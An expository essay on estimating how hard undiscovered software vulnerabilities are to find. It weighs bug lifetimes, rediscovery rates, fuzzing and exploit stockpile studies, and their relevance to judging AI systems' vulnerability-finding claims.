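# Estimating how hard undiscovered software vulnerabilities are to find

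## What does it mean for an undiscovered bug to be hard to find?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to break the program's security, for example by reading private data. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in this field, drew on more than 300,000 public records of vulnerabilities from a single decade. Some of those flaws had been in widely used code for ten years or more before anyone reported them. Software makers, intelligence agencies and, more recently, the people who evaluate AI systems want to know how hard such flaws are to find. Nobody can measure this before someone finds the flaw, and even afterwards there is seldom a record of all the searches that missed it. Researchers therefore infer difficulty from measurable proxies: how long bugs survive in code, how often independent searchers find the same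 one, how long automated testing takes to reach it, and how much buyers pay for it.

### Vulnerabilities, zero-days and fuzzing

Most vulnerabilities begin as ordinary programming mistakes, and security researchers often call them bugs. Heartbleed, which became public in 2014, let outsiders read memory that a program should not have shown them. Whether a behavior is a vulnerability sometimes depends on what the system's owner wants. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) gives the example of a DNS server, which translates internet names into addresses. A server that answers queries from anyone on the internet is working correctly if it is a public service, but that same behavior is a vulnerability if the owner meant it to serve only one local network.

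A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. No fix exists, so whoever holds one can attack every system that runs the software (Schneier, 2014, *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*). Once a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier, which lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE catalogue holds one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. An undiscovered bug has no CVE identifier, and a bug that an intelligence agency found and kept secret usually has none either.

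Much of the search for bugs is automated. Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for failures. *Fuzz testing*, part of the documentation for Google's Fuchsia operating system, describes a loop in which the fuzzer generates an input, runs the code under test on it and checks for abnormal behaviour. A small program called a harness passes the input to the part of the software under test, and the choice of harness largely determines which code the fuzzer can reach. Sanitizers, tools that developers build into the tested program, do most of the checking by reporting memory errors when they occur. Barton Miller started the field around 1990, after a thunderstorm garbled the commands he was sending to a remote computer and a surprising number of Unix programs crashed. He and his students later crashed over a quarter of the common Unix utilities they examined. Modern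 fuzzers also measure which code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code and build further inputs from those. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this continuously for open-source projects. Böhme's *STADS* (2018) put its output at about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 projects.

### The discovery rate

A bug's difficulty can be defined by its discovery rate, which is the chance, per unit of search effort, that a given searcher finds it. The lower the rate, the harder the bug is to find. Effort can be measured in expert hours, processor hours, test inputs, model runs or dollars, as long as the unit stays the same throughout a comparison.

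Suppose that in each hour of work a searcher has a small chance r of finding the bug, whatever happened in the hours before. The bug survives one hour with probability 1 − r and E hours with probability (1 − r)^E, which for small r is very close to exp(−rE). Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* uses this formula for software under random testing, with a separate rate for each bug. The search takes 1/r hours on average, but the time varies a good deal. More than a third of searches would take longer than the average, since exp(−1) is about 0.37.

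Suppose experts find a certain bug at a rate of 1 per 10,000 hours, and they have searched the program for 1,000 hours. Then rE is 0.1, and the bug is still there with probability exp(−0.1), about 90%. A second bug, with a rate of 1 per 100 hours in a program that has been searched for 10 hours, has the same rE and the same chance of surviving. The first bug is a hundred times harder to find, but an observer who knows only that both survived cannot tell which is harder. This is the central problem in inferring difficulty from the outside. Survival depends on the product of rate and effort, and for real software the effort is almost always unknown, because nobody records the total hours that volunteers, employees, criminals and spies have spent on a particular file.

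Knowing the search effort would help set a lower limit on how hard a bug is to find, but not an upper limit. If a bug has survived E hours of search, a rate of 3/E or higher becomes implausible, because a bug with a rate of 3/E would survive that long only about 5% of the time (exp(−3)). After 1,000 hours, for example, it is unlikely that the bug would take an expert fewer than about 330 hours on average. The lower limit is less reliable when a program has many bugs, since about fifty of a thousand bugs with a rate of exactly 3/E would still be there.

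How hard a bug seems to find also depends on the unit of effort. Suppose each test input has a one in a hundred million chance of triggering a bug. OSS-Fuzz's 10 trillion daily inputs, divided evenly among 50 projects, give each project about 200 billion, enough to trigger that bug some 2,000 times a day.

A bug's discovery rate depends on who or what is searching for it. Anderson allows for this with a factor λ: if a tester without access to the source code finds bugs λ times harder to reach, the survival probability becomes exp(−rE/λ). But a single factor for all bugs is too simple because, as Anderson also points out, different bugs are easy for different people to find. Software can look very reliable after one person has tested it at length and then show several bugs quickly when a second tester takes over, even if the second tester is no better. An AI model that reports new bugs in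 a program after years of fuzzing may be in the position of that second tester. Those bugs probably had a low discovery rate for the fuzzers, but a competent human reader might have found some of them in an afternoon if one had looked.

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, which is only roughly true. Experienced testers go first to recently added code, where most bugs are. Fuzzers that keep their successful inputs change their odds of finding a bug as they run. Böhme calls this adaptive bias, and he tested how much it distorts statistical estimates by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. His estimates of how much remained to be discovered still had reasonably low bias, and they improved as the number of inputs grew. A single rate is therefore a usable approximation for a fuzzer, but probably a worse one for a human expert who learns the program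 while reading it.

### This bug, any bug, and a working attack

People who call a bug hard to find may mean that it is hard to find that particular bug, to find any bug at all in the program, or to turn a bug into an attack. These three difficulties can differ enormously.

Anderson gives an extreme example of the difference between the time needed to find a particular bug and the time needed to find any bug. A system contains a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. Because discovery rates add up, someone who tests the system finds some bug about every 1,000 hours. If an attacker finds one this way and a defender then tries to find the same bug before the attacker uses it, the defender has about a 0.1% chance of having found it after a million hours of work. The attacker's find took a thousand hours as a search for any bug, but a search for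 that particular bug would take a billion hours on average. Both figures are correct, and either could apply to a news report that someone has found a program's first new bug in years.

Testing and repair make the next bug harder to find because they tend to remove the bugs that testing triggers most often first. Anderson shows that in a large system, the rate at which testers find the remaining bugs tends towards K/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. Doubling the testing therefore roughly doubles the wait for the next bug. This makes a find in heavily tested software better evidence of skill or effort than a find in new software. However, that evidence concerns the remaining bugs as a group, and the particular bug found may have been one of thousands that would have served equally well.

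Finding a flaw, proving it is real, and attacking with it are also different tasks. Lbath and colleagues define discovery as reporting a weakness without having been pointed to it, and validation as confirming the weakness with an input or procedure that demonstrates it. A crash is often enough for validation, but Spring notes that fuzzers commonly struggle to tell exploitable crashes from mere nuisances. Geer (2019) roughly estimates that a quarter of one percent of flaws are vulnerabilities, based on 40 flaws and 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Fewer still become working attacks, partly because a good attack may need to combine several vulnerabilities. Geer cites security researcher Dave Aitel's view that usable vulnerabilities are common but people who can turn them into weapons are rare.

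*The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, by Aggarwal and Singh of the bug-bounty company HackerOne, wrongly presents a difference in exploiting bugs as a difference in catching them. It relays figures from the AI developer Anthropic, which gave two of its models the same set of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while the newer Claude Mythos Preview produced 181. Because both models started from the same known bugs, the gap measures exploitation and doesn't directly show how hard the bugs were to find.

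### Sparse and dense populations of bugs

If a program has N bugs with the same discovery rate, finding any one of them is N times easier than finding a particular one. This difference is modest in a program with six bugs but outweighs all other factors in one with six thousand.

Schneier argued that whether the United States government should fix the zero-days it knows about or keep them for attack depends largely on how many vulnerabilities there are. If they are sparse, each fix removes a meaningful share of them and may disarm an adversary who holds the same one. If they are plentiful, American and Chinese searchers will mostly find different ones, and fixing a few changes little. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, wrote that removing one vulnerability from six is a worthwhile improvement, but nobody would notice one fewer in six thousand. Schneier thought vulnerabilities were plentiful,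 but that some were harder to find than others. If a program holds thousands of bugs that almost nobody will ever find and a handful that every competent searcher finds in the first week, independent searchers will keep finding the same few.

Errata Security's *Vulns are sparse, code is dense* (2016) offers a compromise. Years of scrutiny can make bugs sparse in one important program, such as the Chrome browser or the encryption library OpenSSL, while the world's software as a whole grows faster than anyone can remove its bugs. Spring argues that we can't expect to run out of vulnerabilities even in a single program, because a general procedure for listing every vulnerable state of any program would also solve the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which Alan Turing proved no procedure can do. Real computers are finite, but 3.5 gigabytes of memory has too many possible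 states to check one by one; the number has more than eight billion digits. Spring may well be right that there is always another bug, but his argument is about how many bugs exist, not how quickly people find them, and a bug that would take every searcher on Earth a million years to find makes no practical difference.

Geer proposed estimating how many bugs are left with a method from wildlife biology. Biologists hunt for a fixed time and remove the n₁ animals they catch, then hunt again for the same time and catch n₂. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the animals present, the original population was n₁²/(n₁ − n₂). For example, catches of 78 and then 57 frogs imply that the pond originally held about 290. The method works for software only if all bugs have the same discovery rate, but some are easier to find than others. The first hunt removes the easy ones, so the second finds far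 fewer bugs and the estimate is too low.

How hard a bug is to find also depends on who is looking. Aggarwal and Singh imagine human testers who find 80 bugs and then 60, which implies 320 in total, and an AI system that finds 800 and then 720 in the same software, which implies 8,000. These numbers are invented, so they can't support the conclusion Aggarwal and Singh draw, that vulnerabilities are dense, but they do illustrate how a weak searcher can mistake a large population for a small one. Lbath and colleagues, who review real measurements, call it an open question whether finding bugs eventually uses them up. One study found no clear depletion in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits.

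### Why AI evaluators care

Tests of AI systems often use known vulnerabilities, which usually have a public CVE record, a patch, and perhaps a detailed blog post. A model trained on this text may recall the answer instead of working it out. It cannot recall a bug that nobody has described, though it may have read about a similar one, since programmers repeat their mistakes. A newly found bug can also be easy to confirm. If the model supplies an input that makes a sanitizer report a memory error, anyone can run that input again to check. This does not work for every kind of vulnerability, because some, such as a server responding to unauthorized users, do not cause a crash.

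For these reasons, newly found bugs have become prominent evidence of what AI can do. According to Lbath and colleagues, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention.

There is no scale for measuring how hard an undiscovered bug is to find. For a prepared exercise, an evaluator can pay experts to solve it, record how long they take, and then say that a model solved a ten-hour problem. No such time exists for a bug that no human had found. The evaluator also does not know how many bugs the model missed in real software, which is why Lbath and colleagues score systems on the share of their reports that hold up. Evaluators can count the misses if they use synthetic vulnerabilities, which are flaws inserted deliberately, but these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.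 In addition, "new" generally means new to the maintainers, and someone else may have found the bug years earlier without disclosing it.

Each of the four proxies supplies part of the missing scale, and each depends on something that its users rarely get to see.

| Proxy | What it observes | What it needs and does not observe |
|---|---|---|
| Code lifetime | Time from the change that introduced a bug to the change that fixed it | How much search effort the code received in that time, and from whom |
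| Rediscovery | How often two or more parties independently find and report the same bug | How hard each party searched, how similar their methods were, and what they found but never reported |
| Time to discovery in fuzzing | Inputs or processor time before a fuzzer first triggers a bug | The rate for bugs still unfound when testing stopped, and the rate for searchers who do not work like a fuzzer |
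| Exploit and bounty prices | What brokers and software makers offer or pay | How much of the price covers finding the bug, as opposed to building a reliable attack or meeting strong demand |

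## Does a bug that survived for decades have to be hard to find?

A bug can survive for decades because it is hard to find and many people missed it, or because few people looked. Its age alone does not show which, though news of newly found bugs often mentions it. Anthropic, for example, announced in 2026 that Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg.

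### Dating a bug

Open-source projects keep their code in version control systems such as git, which record each change, or commit, with its date. A vulnerability's code lifetime runs from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. Researchers can often identify the fix because many developers put the CVE identifier or a bug number in the commit message. The commit that introduced the vulnerability is harder to identify because the developer seldom knew they were introducing one.

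One way to find a flaw's origin is to read successively older versions of the code until the flaw disappears. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, did this by hand for 140 vulnerabilities in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. Larger studies rely on git's "blame" command, which shows the commit that last changed a line. If a fix alters a line, the commit that last changed it before the fix may have introduced the flaw. This method can pick the wrong commit if someone has since reformatted the line, and a fix that only adds a missing check leaves no old line to trace. A single CVE record can also cover several mistakes. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes a record for Linux's Bluetooth drivers that traced back to five commits spread over eight years.

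Li and Paxson, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, examined fixes for more than 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 projects. They used the blame command to date every line that a fix changed or deleted, and took the most recent date as a lower limit on the bug's age. For 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, this limit was under ten days. They inspected these cases and found that the bugs were older, but someone had happened to edit the same area shortly before the fix.

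Identifying the exact commit that introduced a bug is even harder. VCCFinder's developers checked a sample of the tool's results by hand and put its accuracy at 96%. But when Alexopoulos and colleagues tested its method on bugs that maintainers and other researchers had already traced to their origins, it was right only about 40% of the time. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues checked 376 of their own program's matches between vulnerabilities and contributing commits and found that 68% were correct.

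Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore estimated average lifetimes instead of dating single bugs. For each fix, they averaged the dates of all the commits that the blame command returned, weighting each commit by how often it came up. If three changes in a fix trace back to 2010 and one to 2014, the estimated origin is 2011. When tested on 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, their method gave lifetimes that were 117 days too long on average, while Li and Paxson's gave lifetimes that were 347 days too short.

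The estimate of a single bug's age is of little use because its errors have a standard deviation of more than 900 days. One bug's age is trustworthy only if a person has traced it through the code. But some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors largely cancel out when averaged over a big group. With 100 vulnerabilities, the margin of error on the average age is about 176 days, assuming the method has no overall bias.

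### How long vulnerabilities last

Alexopoulos and colleagues applied their method to 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, each with at least 100 published vulnerabilities. The average lifetime across 5,436 vulnerabilities was 4.1 years, and the median was 3.0.

| Project | What it is | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Network traffic recorder | 8.7 | 8.9 |
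| PHP | Programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PostgreSQL | Database | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Wireshark | Network analyser | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| QEMU | Machine emulator | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Linux | Operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| FFmpeg | Video library | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Chromium | Web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |

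A bug cannot be older than the code it sits in, and some projects replace their code much faster than others, so tcpdump's bugs are not necessarily four times as hard to find as Chromium's. To measure code age, Alexopoulos and colleagues took each project as it stood on 1 July of each year and dated the last change to every line. Vulnerability lifetimes closely followed code age. Both increased over the years in Linux and Chromium, and both fell slightly in Firefox. The researchers therefore advise against comparing raw lifetimes between projects, and suggest comparing the lifetime of a project's vulnerabilities with the age of its code.

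OpenBSD shows the same link between old bugs and old code. Of the vulnerabilities that people reported over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the first version that Ozment and Schechter studied, but 61% of the lines in the last version also dated from that first version. These original vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. The true figure is higher, because Ozment and Schechter measured lifetimes only from the first version in the study, and some of the bugs were still undiscovered when it ended.

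In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities, and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes on average, even though it had almost ten times as many relative to its size. The authors suggest that Firefox's larger developer community, public test versions and well-organised bug tracker may explain this. If so, Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes because more people were looking for them.

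Studies of more varied software report shorter lifetimes, partly because their methods give only minimum lifetimes. In half of the projects Li and Paxson studied, the median vulnerability had been in the code for more than 438 days. A third of all the vulnerabilities in their study had lasted over three years, and one in the login system Kerberos had lasted over 21 years. They found almost no relation between a vulnerability's severity and its lifetime (a correlation of −0.06). Iannone and colleagues found that half of 3,663 vulnerabilities went unfixed for at least 511 days.

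The largest recent dataset covers the Linux kernel. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag naming the commit that introduced it, so researchers don't have to infer the commit from git blame. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 of these tags and found an average bug lifetime of 2.1 years and a median of 0.7 years. About 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years. The oldest lasted 20.7 years, which is about as long as the kernel has used git, so that bug may well be older.

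Most of these are ordinary bugs, and only 158 of the records have a CVE identifier. This may partly explain why Qu's average is less than half the 4.7 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues found for kernel vulnerabilities. Developers fix many bugs before the next release, and those usually don't get a CVE identifier, so studies based on CVE records miss many of the shortest-lived bugs.

### The case for old bugs being hard

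The best argument for treating a bug's age as a sign of difficulty is that searchers find the easy bugs first, so the bugs that remain after a long search are mostly hard ones. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) made an early version of this argument about Sendmail, a mail program notorious for its security holes. He wanted to know who had audited the software, how extensively, and how complex the remaining bugs were. Sendmail's recent holes were complex and far from obvious, and Christey did not think its history made it less secure than other programs.

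Suppose a program starts with 1,000 easy bugs and 1,000 hard ones. With a normal amount of attention, each easy bug has a discovery rate of 0.5 a year and each hard bug a rate of 0.05, so they take 2 and 20 years to find on average. An easy bug survives ten years with probability exp(−5), or 0.7%, and a hard bug with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%. About 7 easy bugs and 607 hard ones are left, so 99% of the survivors are hard. The next bug someone finds has about a 90% chance of being hard, which is lower than 99% because each remaining easy bug is ten times as likely to turn up as each hard one.

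If the program gets only a tenth of that attention, ten years of search amount to one year at the normal level, and about 607 easy bugs and 951 hard ones survive. Only 61% of the survivors are hard, compared with 50% at the start, and the next bug found has about a 14% chance of being hard. The bugs in both programs are the same age, but in the neglected program their age is only weak evidence that they are hard to find.

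A bug's age is therefore evidence that it is hard to find only to the extent that people were searching the code during that time. Surviving one year in a heavily searched browser can be better evidence of difficulty than surviving ten years in a driver that nobody reads.

### Do bugs differ enough for the argument to work?

The survivorship argument also assumes that some bugs are much harder to find than others. Alexopoulos and colleagues doubt this, writing that their results are consistent with all vulnerabilities in a project being equally hard to find and searchers finding them in random order. If that were true, a bug that had survived for twenty years would be no harder to find than one introduced yesterday.

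One of their reasons is that the type of vulnerability makes no clear difference to how long it lasts. Li and Paxson found that buffer overflows, a kind of memory error, had a median lifetime of 781 days, against 230 for SQL injection, a flaw in how websites query databases. Alexopoulos and colleagues also saw differences between types when they pooled their 11 projects, but these disappeared when they looked at Linux, Chromium and Firefox separately. The pooled differences arose because vulnerabilities last longer in some projects, and those projects have more of certain types.

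Qu's kernel data suggest that some types of bug take longer to find than others. Race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations overlap in a particular way, took 5.1 years to find on average, while bugs in which the program follows a null pointer took 2.2 years. Both figures come from one project, so differences between projects cannot explain the gap, although differences between parts of the kernel might. Qu also sorted the bugs by keywords in commit messages, which is a crude method. Even if every type had the same average lifetime, there could still be easy and hard bugs within each type.

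Alexopoulos and colleagues' other reason is that bug lifetimes closely follow an exponential curve up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of their data. The exponential curve fits the data better than the power-law and lognormal curves they tried. Lifetimes would follow an exponential curve if every bug had the same discovery rate and search effort never changed.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers only have lifetimes for bugs that someone has found. In the well-searched program above, the average lifetime of all 2,000 bugs will eventually be 11 years. But a researcher who studies the program after ten years sees only the 993 easy bugs and 393 hard ones that people have found by then, and their average lifetime is 2.7 years. The lifetimes of these 1,386 bugs also stay within 2.5 percentage points of an exponential curve with the same average, about as close as the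 real data came. So a program whose bugs differ tenfold in difficulty can produce the same kind of curve as one whose bugs are all equally hard to find. The exponential fit neither rules out nor supports the survivorship argument.

The same selection effect can make it look as if people find bugs much faster than they used to. In Qu's data, kernel bugs from 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and bugs from 2022 only 0.8, but as Qu points out, a bug from 2022 has not had time to last ten years. Qu considers it fairer to compare the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%. But the 69% leaves out bugs from 2022 that nobody has found yet, so it will fall as people find them. The 0% is also hard to believe, since it means developers fixed none of 1,033 bugs within a year. More likely, few developers were using the tag then.

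### Years are a poor measure of effort

Ozment and Schechter found that reports of OpenBSD's original vulnerabilities became less frequent over time. This decline would be expected if the survivorship argument were right, but also if searchers had lost interest. They recognised that they could not tell how much harder the vulnerabilities had become to find without knowing the effort and skill of the people searching. Rescorla had earlier studied other systems in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* and could not rule out that the rate of finds stayed constant. Even a constant rate would not prove that the remaining bugs were as easy to find as the earlier ones, because people may have been searching harder.

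There is some evidence that the number of vulnerabilities found depends on the number of people working on them. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rose and fell in proportion to the number of people who contributed fixes. But the reverse could also be true, because more reports may bring in more people to deal with them.

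Search effort also varies within a program. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that in some projects the average age of the code was growing faster than the lifetimes of vulnerabilities, which they took as a sign that the oldest code might be running out of vulnerabilities. Another possible explanation is that nobody is looking there. They don't believe people search old code very differently from even older code, but they did not measure this. Qu found that bugs lasted longest in the drivers for CAN, a network standard used in vehicles, at 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.4 years in graphics code. Qu's explanation is that few people test the CAN code, whereas the graphics code probably benefits from dedicated fuzzing.

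Sometimes a bug lasts for decades because nobody runs the right test. Qu describes a kernel bug that a developer introduced in August 2006 while fixing a different problem. In some circumstances the kernel counted one more user of an object than there was, so it never freed the object's memory. This caused no immediate crash, and the bug lasted 19 years. The developer who fixed it in 2025 could reproduce it in about 20 minutes by running one existing test in a loop. Choosing the right test is easier once the bug is known, but a searcher who routinely ran that test in a loop would have had a discovery rate of about three per hour.

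People may have searched a piece of code heavily but in only one way. Alexopoulos and colleagues looked at the five longest-lived vulnerabilities among those with known origins. Four were in Linux and had each lasted more than 13 years. The kernel fuzzer syzkaller had found two of them, both in USB drivers. People had fuzzed the kernel's USB code and reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017, then found another batch when the work resumed in 2019. Researchers using a different fuzzing method then found still more in versions of the kernel that others had already fuzzed extensively.

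Modern fuzzers began to spread around 2016, so Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory errors in Linux to rise for a while as old bugs were found, and then to fall. They saw neither change, despite a very large increase in search effort. One possible reason is that new fuzzing methods keep finding old bugs. Another is that most of the kernel bugs syzkaller finds never receive a CVE identifier, so they are missing from the data.

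### Old bugs that someone may already have known

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, reject bug age as a measure of what an AI model can do. They argue that age measures neither how serious a bug is nor how hard it was to find. A twenty-year-old mistake in code that no attacker can reach matters less than a two-week-old flaw that lets an attacker corrupt memory over the network. They say bug age has become a popular measure because it makes good marketing.

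They also point out that a bug's age shows only how long it went unfixed, not how long it went unknown. Intelligence contractors, exploit brokers and independent researchers have been searching mature software for more than two decades, and they don't publish most of what they find. Detailed technical accounts that appeared unusually soon after a fix have sometimes been a sign that other people already knew about the bug or were close to finding it.

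Secret finds weaken the survivorship argument because a bug becomes public only when someone finds and reports it. The effort E in the formula exp(−rE) should therefore include only work by people who would have reported the bug. If nine-tenths of the search effort in the well-searched program comes from people who keep their finds secret, hard bugs make up 61% of those still unfixed after ten years, the same share as in the neglected program. Secret searchers may have found many of the easy bugs long ago and left them in place.

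Pesoli and colleagues are right about severity, and Li and Paxson support them by finding almost no correlation between severity and lifetime. But they go too far on difficulty. A bug's age is a poor measure of difficulty when nobody knows how much effort went into looking for it, but if many capable people have searched the code for years and would have reported what they found, a bug they all missed was probably hard for them to find. A documented audit of the file, or records showing that fuzzing reached its code, would support that conclusion. The bug's age would then add little, except to show which of those searches took place while the bug was there.

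A record of the finder's own effort would also help. Pesoli and colleagues want reports of AI-found vulnerabilities to give the number of runs, the cost of the failed runs, the time until the first useful find, and how much engineering went into the system around the model. These figures would show how hard it was for that system to find bugs in that software, but not how hard it had been for the people who searched before.

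## How often do two searchers find the same bug independently?

Security researchers call it a rediscovery or a collision when two people find the same bug independently. How often this happens is a second way to judge how hard bugs are to find. An old bug may have had few people looking for it, but a rediscovery shows that more than one searcher could find the bug. In a famous case, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in OpenSSL for years.

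Independent rediscoveries are hard to count because the second finder has little reason to come forward once a bug is public, and someone who keeps a bug secret has no reason to. Two teams published estimates in 2017, but their headline figures differ by more than a factor of two.

### A private stock of zero-days

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses records of a kind that outsiders almost never see. They cover 207 exploits (working attacks) for zero-days, dating from 2002 to 2016, and came from an anonymous group of vulnerability researchers, called BUSBY in the study. Some of BUSBY's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. Another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent, were left out because they were too sensitive.

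Three analysts then checked whether anyone else had found the same flaws. They spent 30 to 45 minutes on each, searching vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the web. By March 2016, outsiders had made 75 of the 207 public, and BUSBY had disclosed 8 itself. Another 79 were still unknown to the public, including 13 in products nobody maintained any more. In 21 cases developers had removed the flaw while rewriting the code, apparently without noticing it. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

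The exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed said they lost most of their exploits to rewrites and fewer to rediscovery. In BUSBY's records, however, outside disclosures would outnumber rewrites even if all 24 uncertain cases were rewrites.

Ablon and Bogart found that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in a stockpile each year, and that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average. A quarter of exploits last no more than 1.5 years, and another quarter last more than 9.5. They measured these lifespans from the day BUSBY found the vulnerability, so the flaws had been in the code for longer.

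The 5.7% yearly chance of becoming public and the 6.9-year average life can't both be right if every exploit has the same constant chance. A 5.7% chance each year would give an average life of about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a yearly chance of about 13.5%.

### Where the 6.9 years and the 5.7% come from

About half of the exploits in the life-expectancy calculation were still secret when the study ended, so nobody knew how long they would last. Leaving them out would make the average too short, because only the exploits with shorter lives would remain. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive at the end of a trial. The usual solution is to count all the time each patient or exploit was under observation, including those that outlasted the study.

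Ablon and Bogart used the 127 exploits that had a known starting date and were either still secret or made public by someone else. In their year-by-year table, 63 exploits became public over a total of about 434 exploit-years, a rate of 0.145 per exploit-year. If the rate is constant, the average life is 1/0.145, or 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. Their summary mistakenly presents this interval as the likely life of any given exploit, but half of the exploits have lives shorter than 1.5 years or longer than 9.5 years.

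The quartiles come from the Kaplan-Meier method, which does not assume that exploits become public at a constant rate. When one of ten exploits under observation becomes public, for example, the method reduces the estimated share still secret by a tenth. The estimated median life was 5.1 years. The upper quartile of 9.5 years is much less certain, because the estimated share still secret was 33% after eight years and fell below 25% only when one of the last three exploits under observation became public.

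To get the 5.7%, Ablon and Bogart imagined an organization that checks its stockpile at regular intervals and throws out whatever has become public. They calculated the percentage lost in each 365-day window and took the median, 5.76%. Unusually bad years have little effect on a median. If a stockpile lost 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 24% in five successive years, the median would be 5% but the mean would be 8%. BUSBY's losses varied a lot from year to year, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. Ablon and Bogart also counted exploits that had ended in a rewrite or whose status was uncertain, which they left out of the life-expectancy calculation. Including them lowers the percentage lost to outsiders.

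The median is even less informative for shorter windows. It was 0.87% for 90 days and zero for 30 days, because most months had no collisions. For the full 14 years, Ablon and Bogart give a collision rate of 40%, or 36% without the eight vulnerabilities that BUSBY disclosed itself.

The 13.5% is therefore the better estimate of the chance that outsiders will disclose a particular secret vulnerability within a year. It may still be too low for newly found vulnerabilities and too high for old ones. Of the 127 exploits, 26 became public in their first year. In the second year 10 of the remaining 96 did, and in the third 8 of 79. Ablon and Bogart considered the rate roughly constant, given the wide margins of error. But the observed rate was higher in the first year than in the next two, as we would expect from the survivorship argument.

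Ablon and Bogart also tested whether vulnerability type, operating system, open or closed source code, or exploit type predicted a long life, and found no statistically significant differences. Exploits for Linux lasted 8.6 years on average and those for Windows 6.4, but the margins of error overlap widely. With only 63 disclosures to study, they could easily have missed a real difference. A former manager of exploit developers suggested that a vulnerability will last longest if it belongs to a class that other researchers have already examined thoroughly. Others in the field agreed with this version of the survivorship argument, and they all had a professional interest in getting it right.

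### Duplicate reports to software makers

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied rediscovery among people who report the bugs they find. The researchers examined the records of four open-source projects and counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if two parties had reported it independently. In practice, this meant the project had credited both parties or had marked one report as a duplicate of the other. One of the parties could be the software maker. For example, an independent researcher reported a Chrome bug on 3 February 2011, and a Microsoft researcher reported it 11 days later.

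The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities with at least one duplicate, so a vulnerability with eleven duplicates counts once. Herr and his co-authors included only vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where they added those of medium severity. These are the figures in their revised version of October 2017:

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With duplicates | Rediscovery rate |
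|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The first version, published that July, gave a rate of 17.1% for Firefox and about three percentage points higher for Chrome. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those duplicates were bugs that one person, or Google's automated testing system, ClusterFuzz, had reported twice. The researchers then checked the labelled duplicates by hand and removed these, keeping the cases where ClusterFuzz and an outsider had found the same bug.

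Herr's slides for the 2017 Black Hat security conference gave another set of rates, 6.2% for Chrome and 10.1% overall. The slides list nearly as many Chrome vulnerabilities as the October version, but only 108 duplicates compared with 195. The rate evidently depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate.

Earlier researchers had mostly reported lower rates. Herr and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which Andy Ozment counted how often Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder. They give his result as just under 8% in one place and 6.84% in another. In 2013 Matthew Finifter and colleagues put the rate for Chrome at 4.6%, less than half of what Herr and colleagues later found for it. Some of that difference may be real, since rates vary from year to year as more people join the search. In a simulation that Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel presented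 in 2015, 9% of bugs collided in immature software and less than 1% in hardened software.

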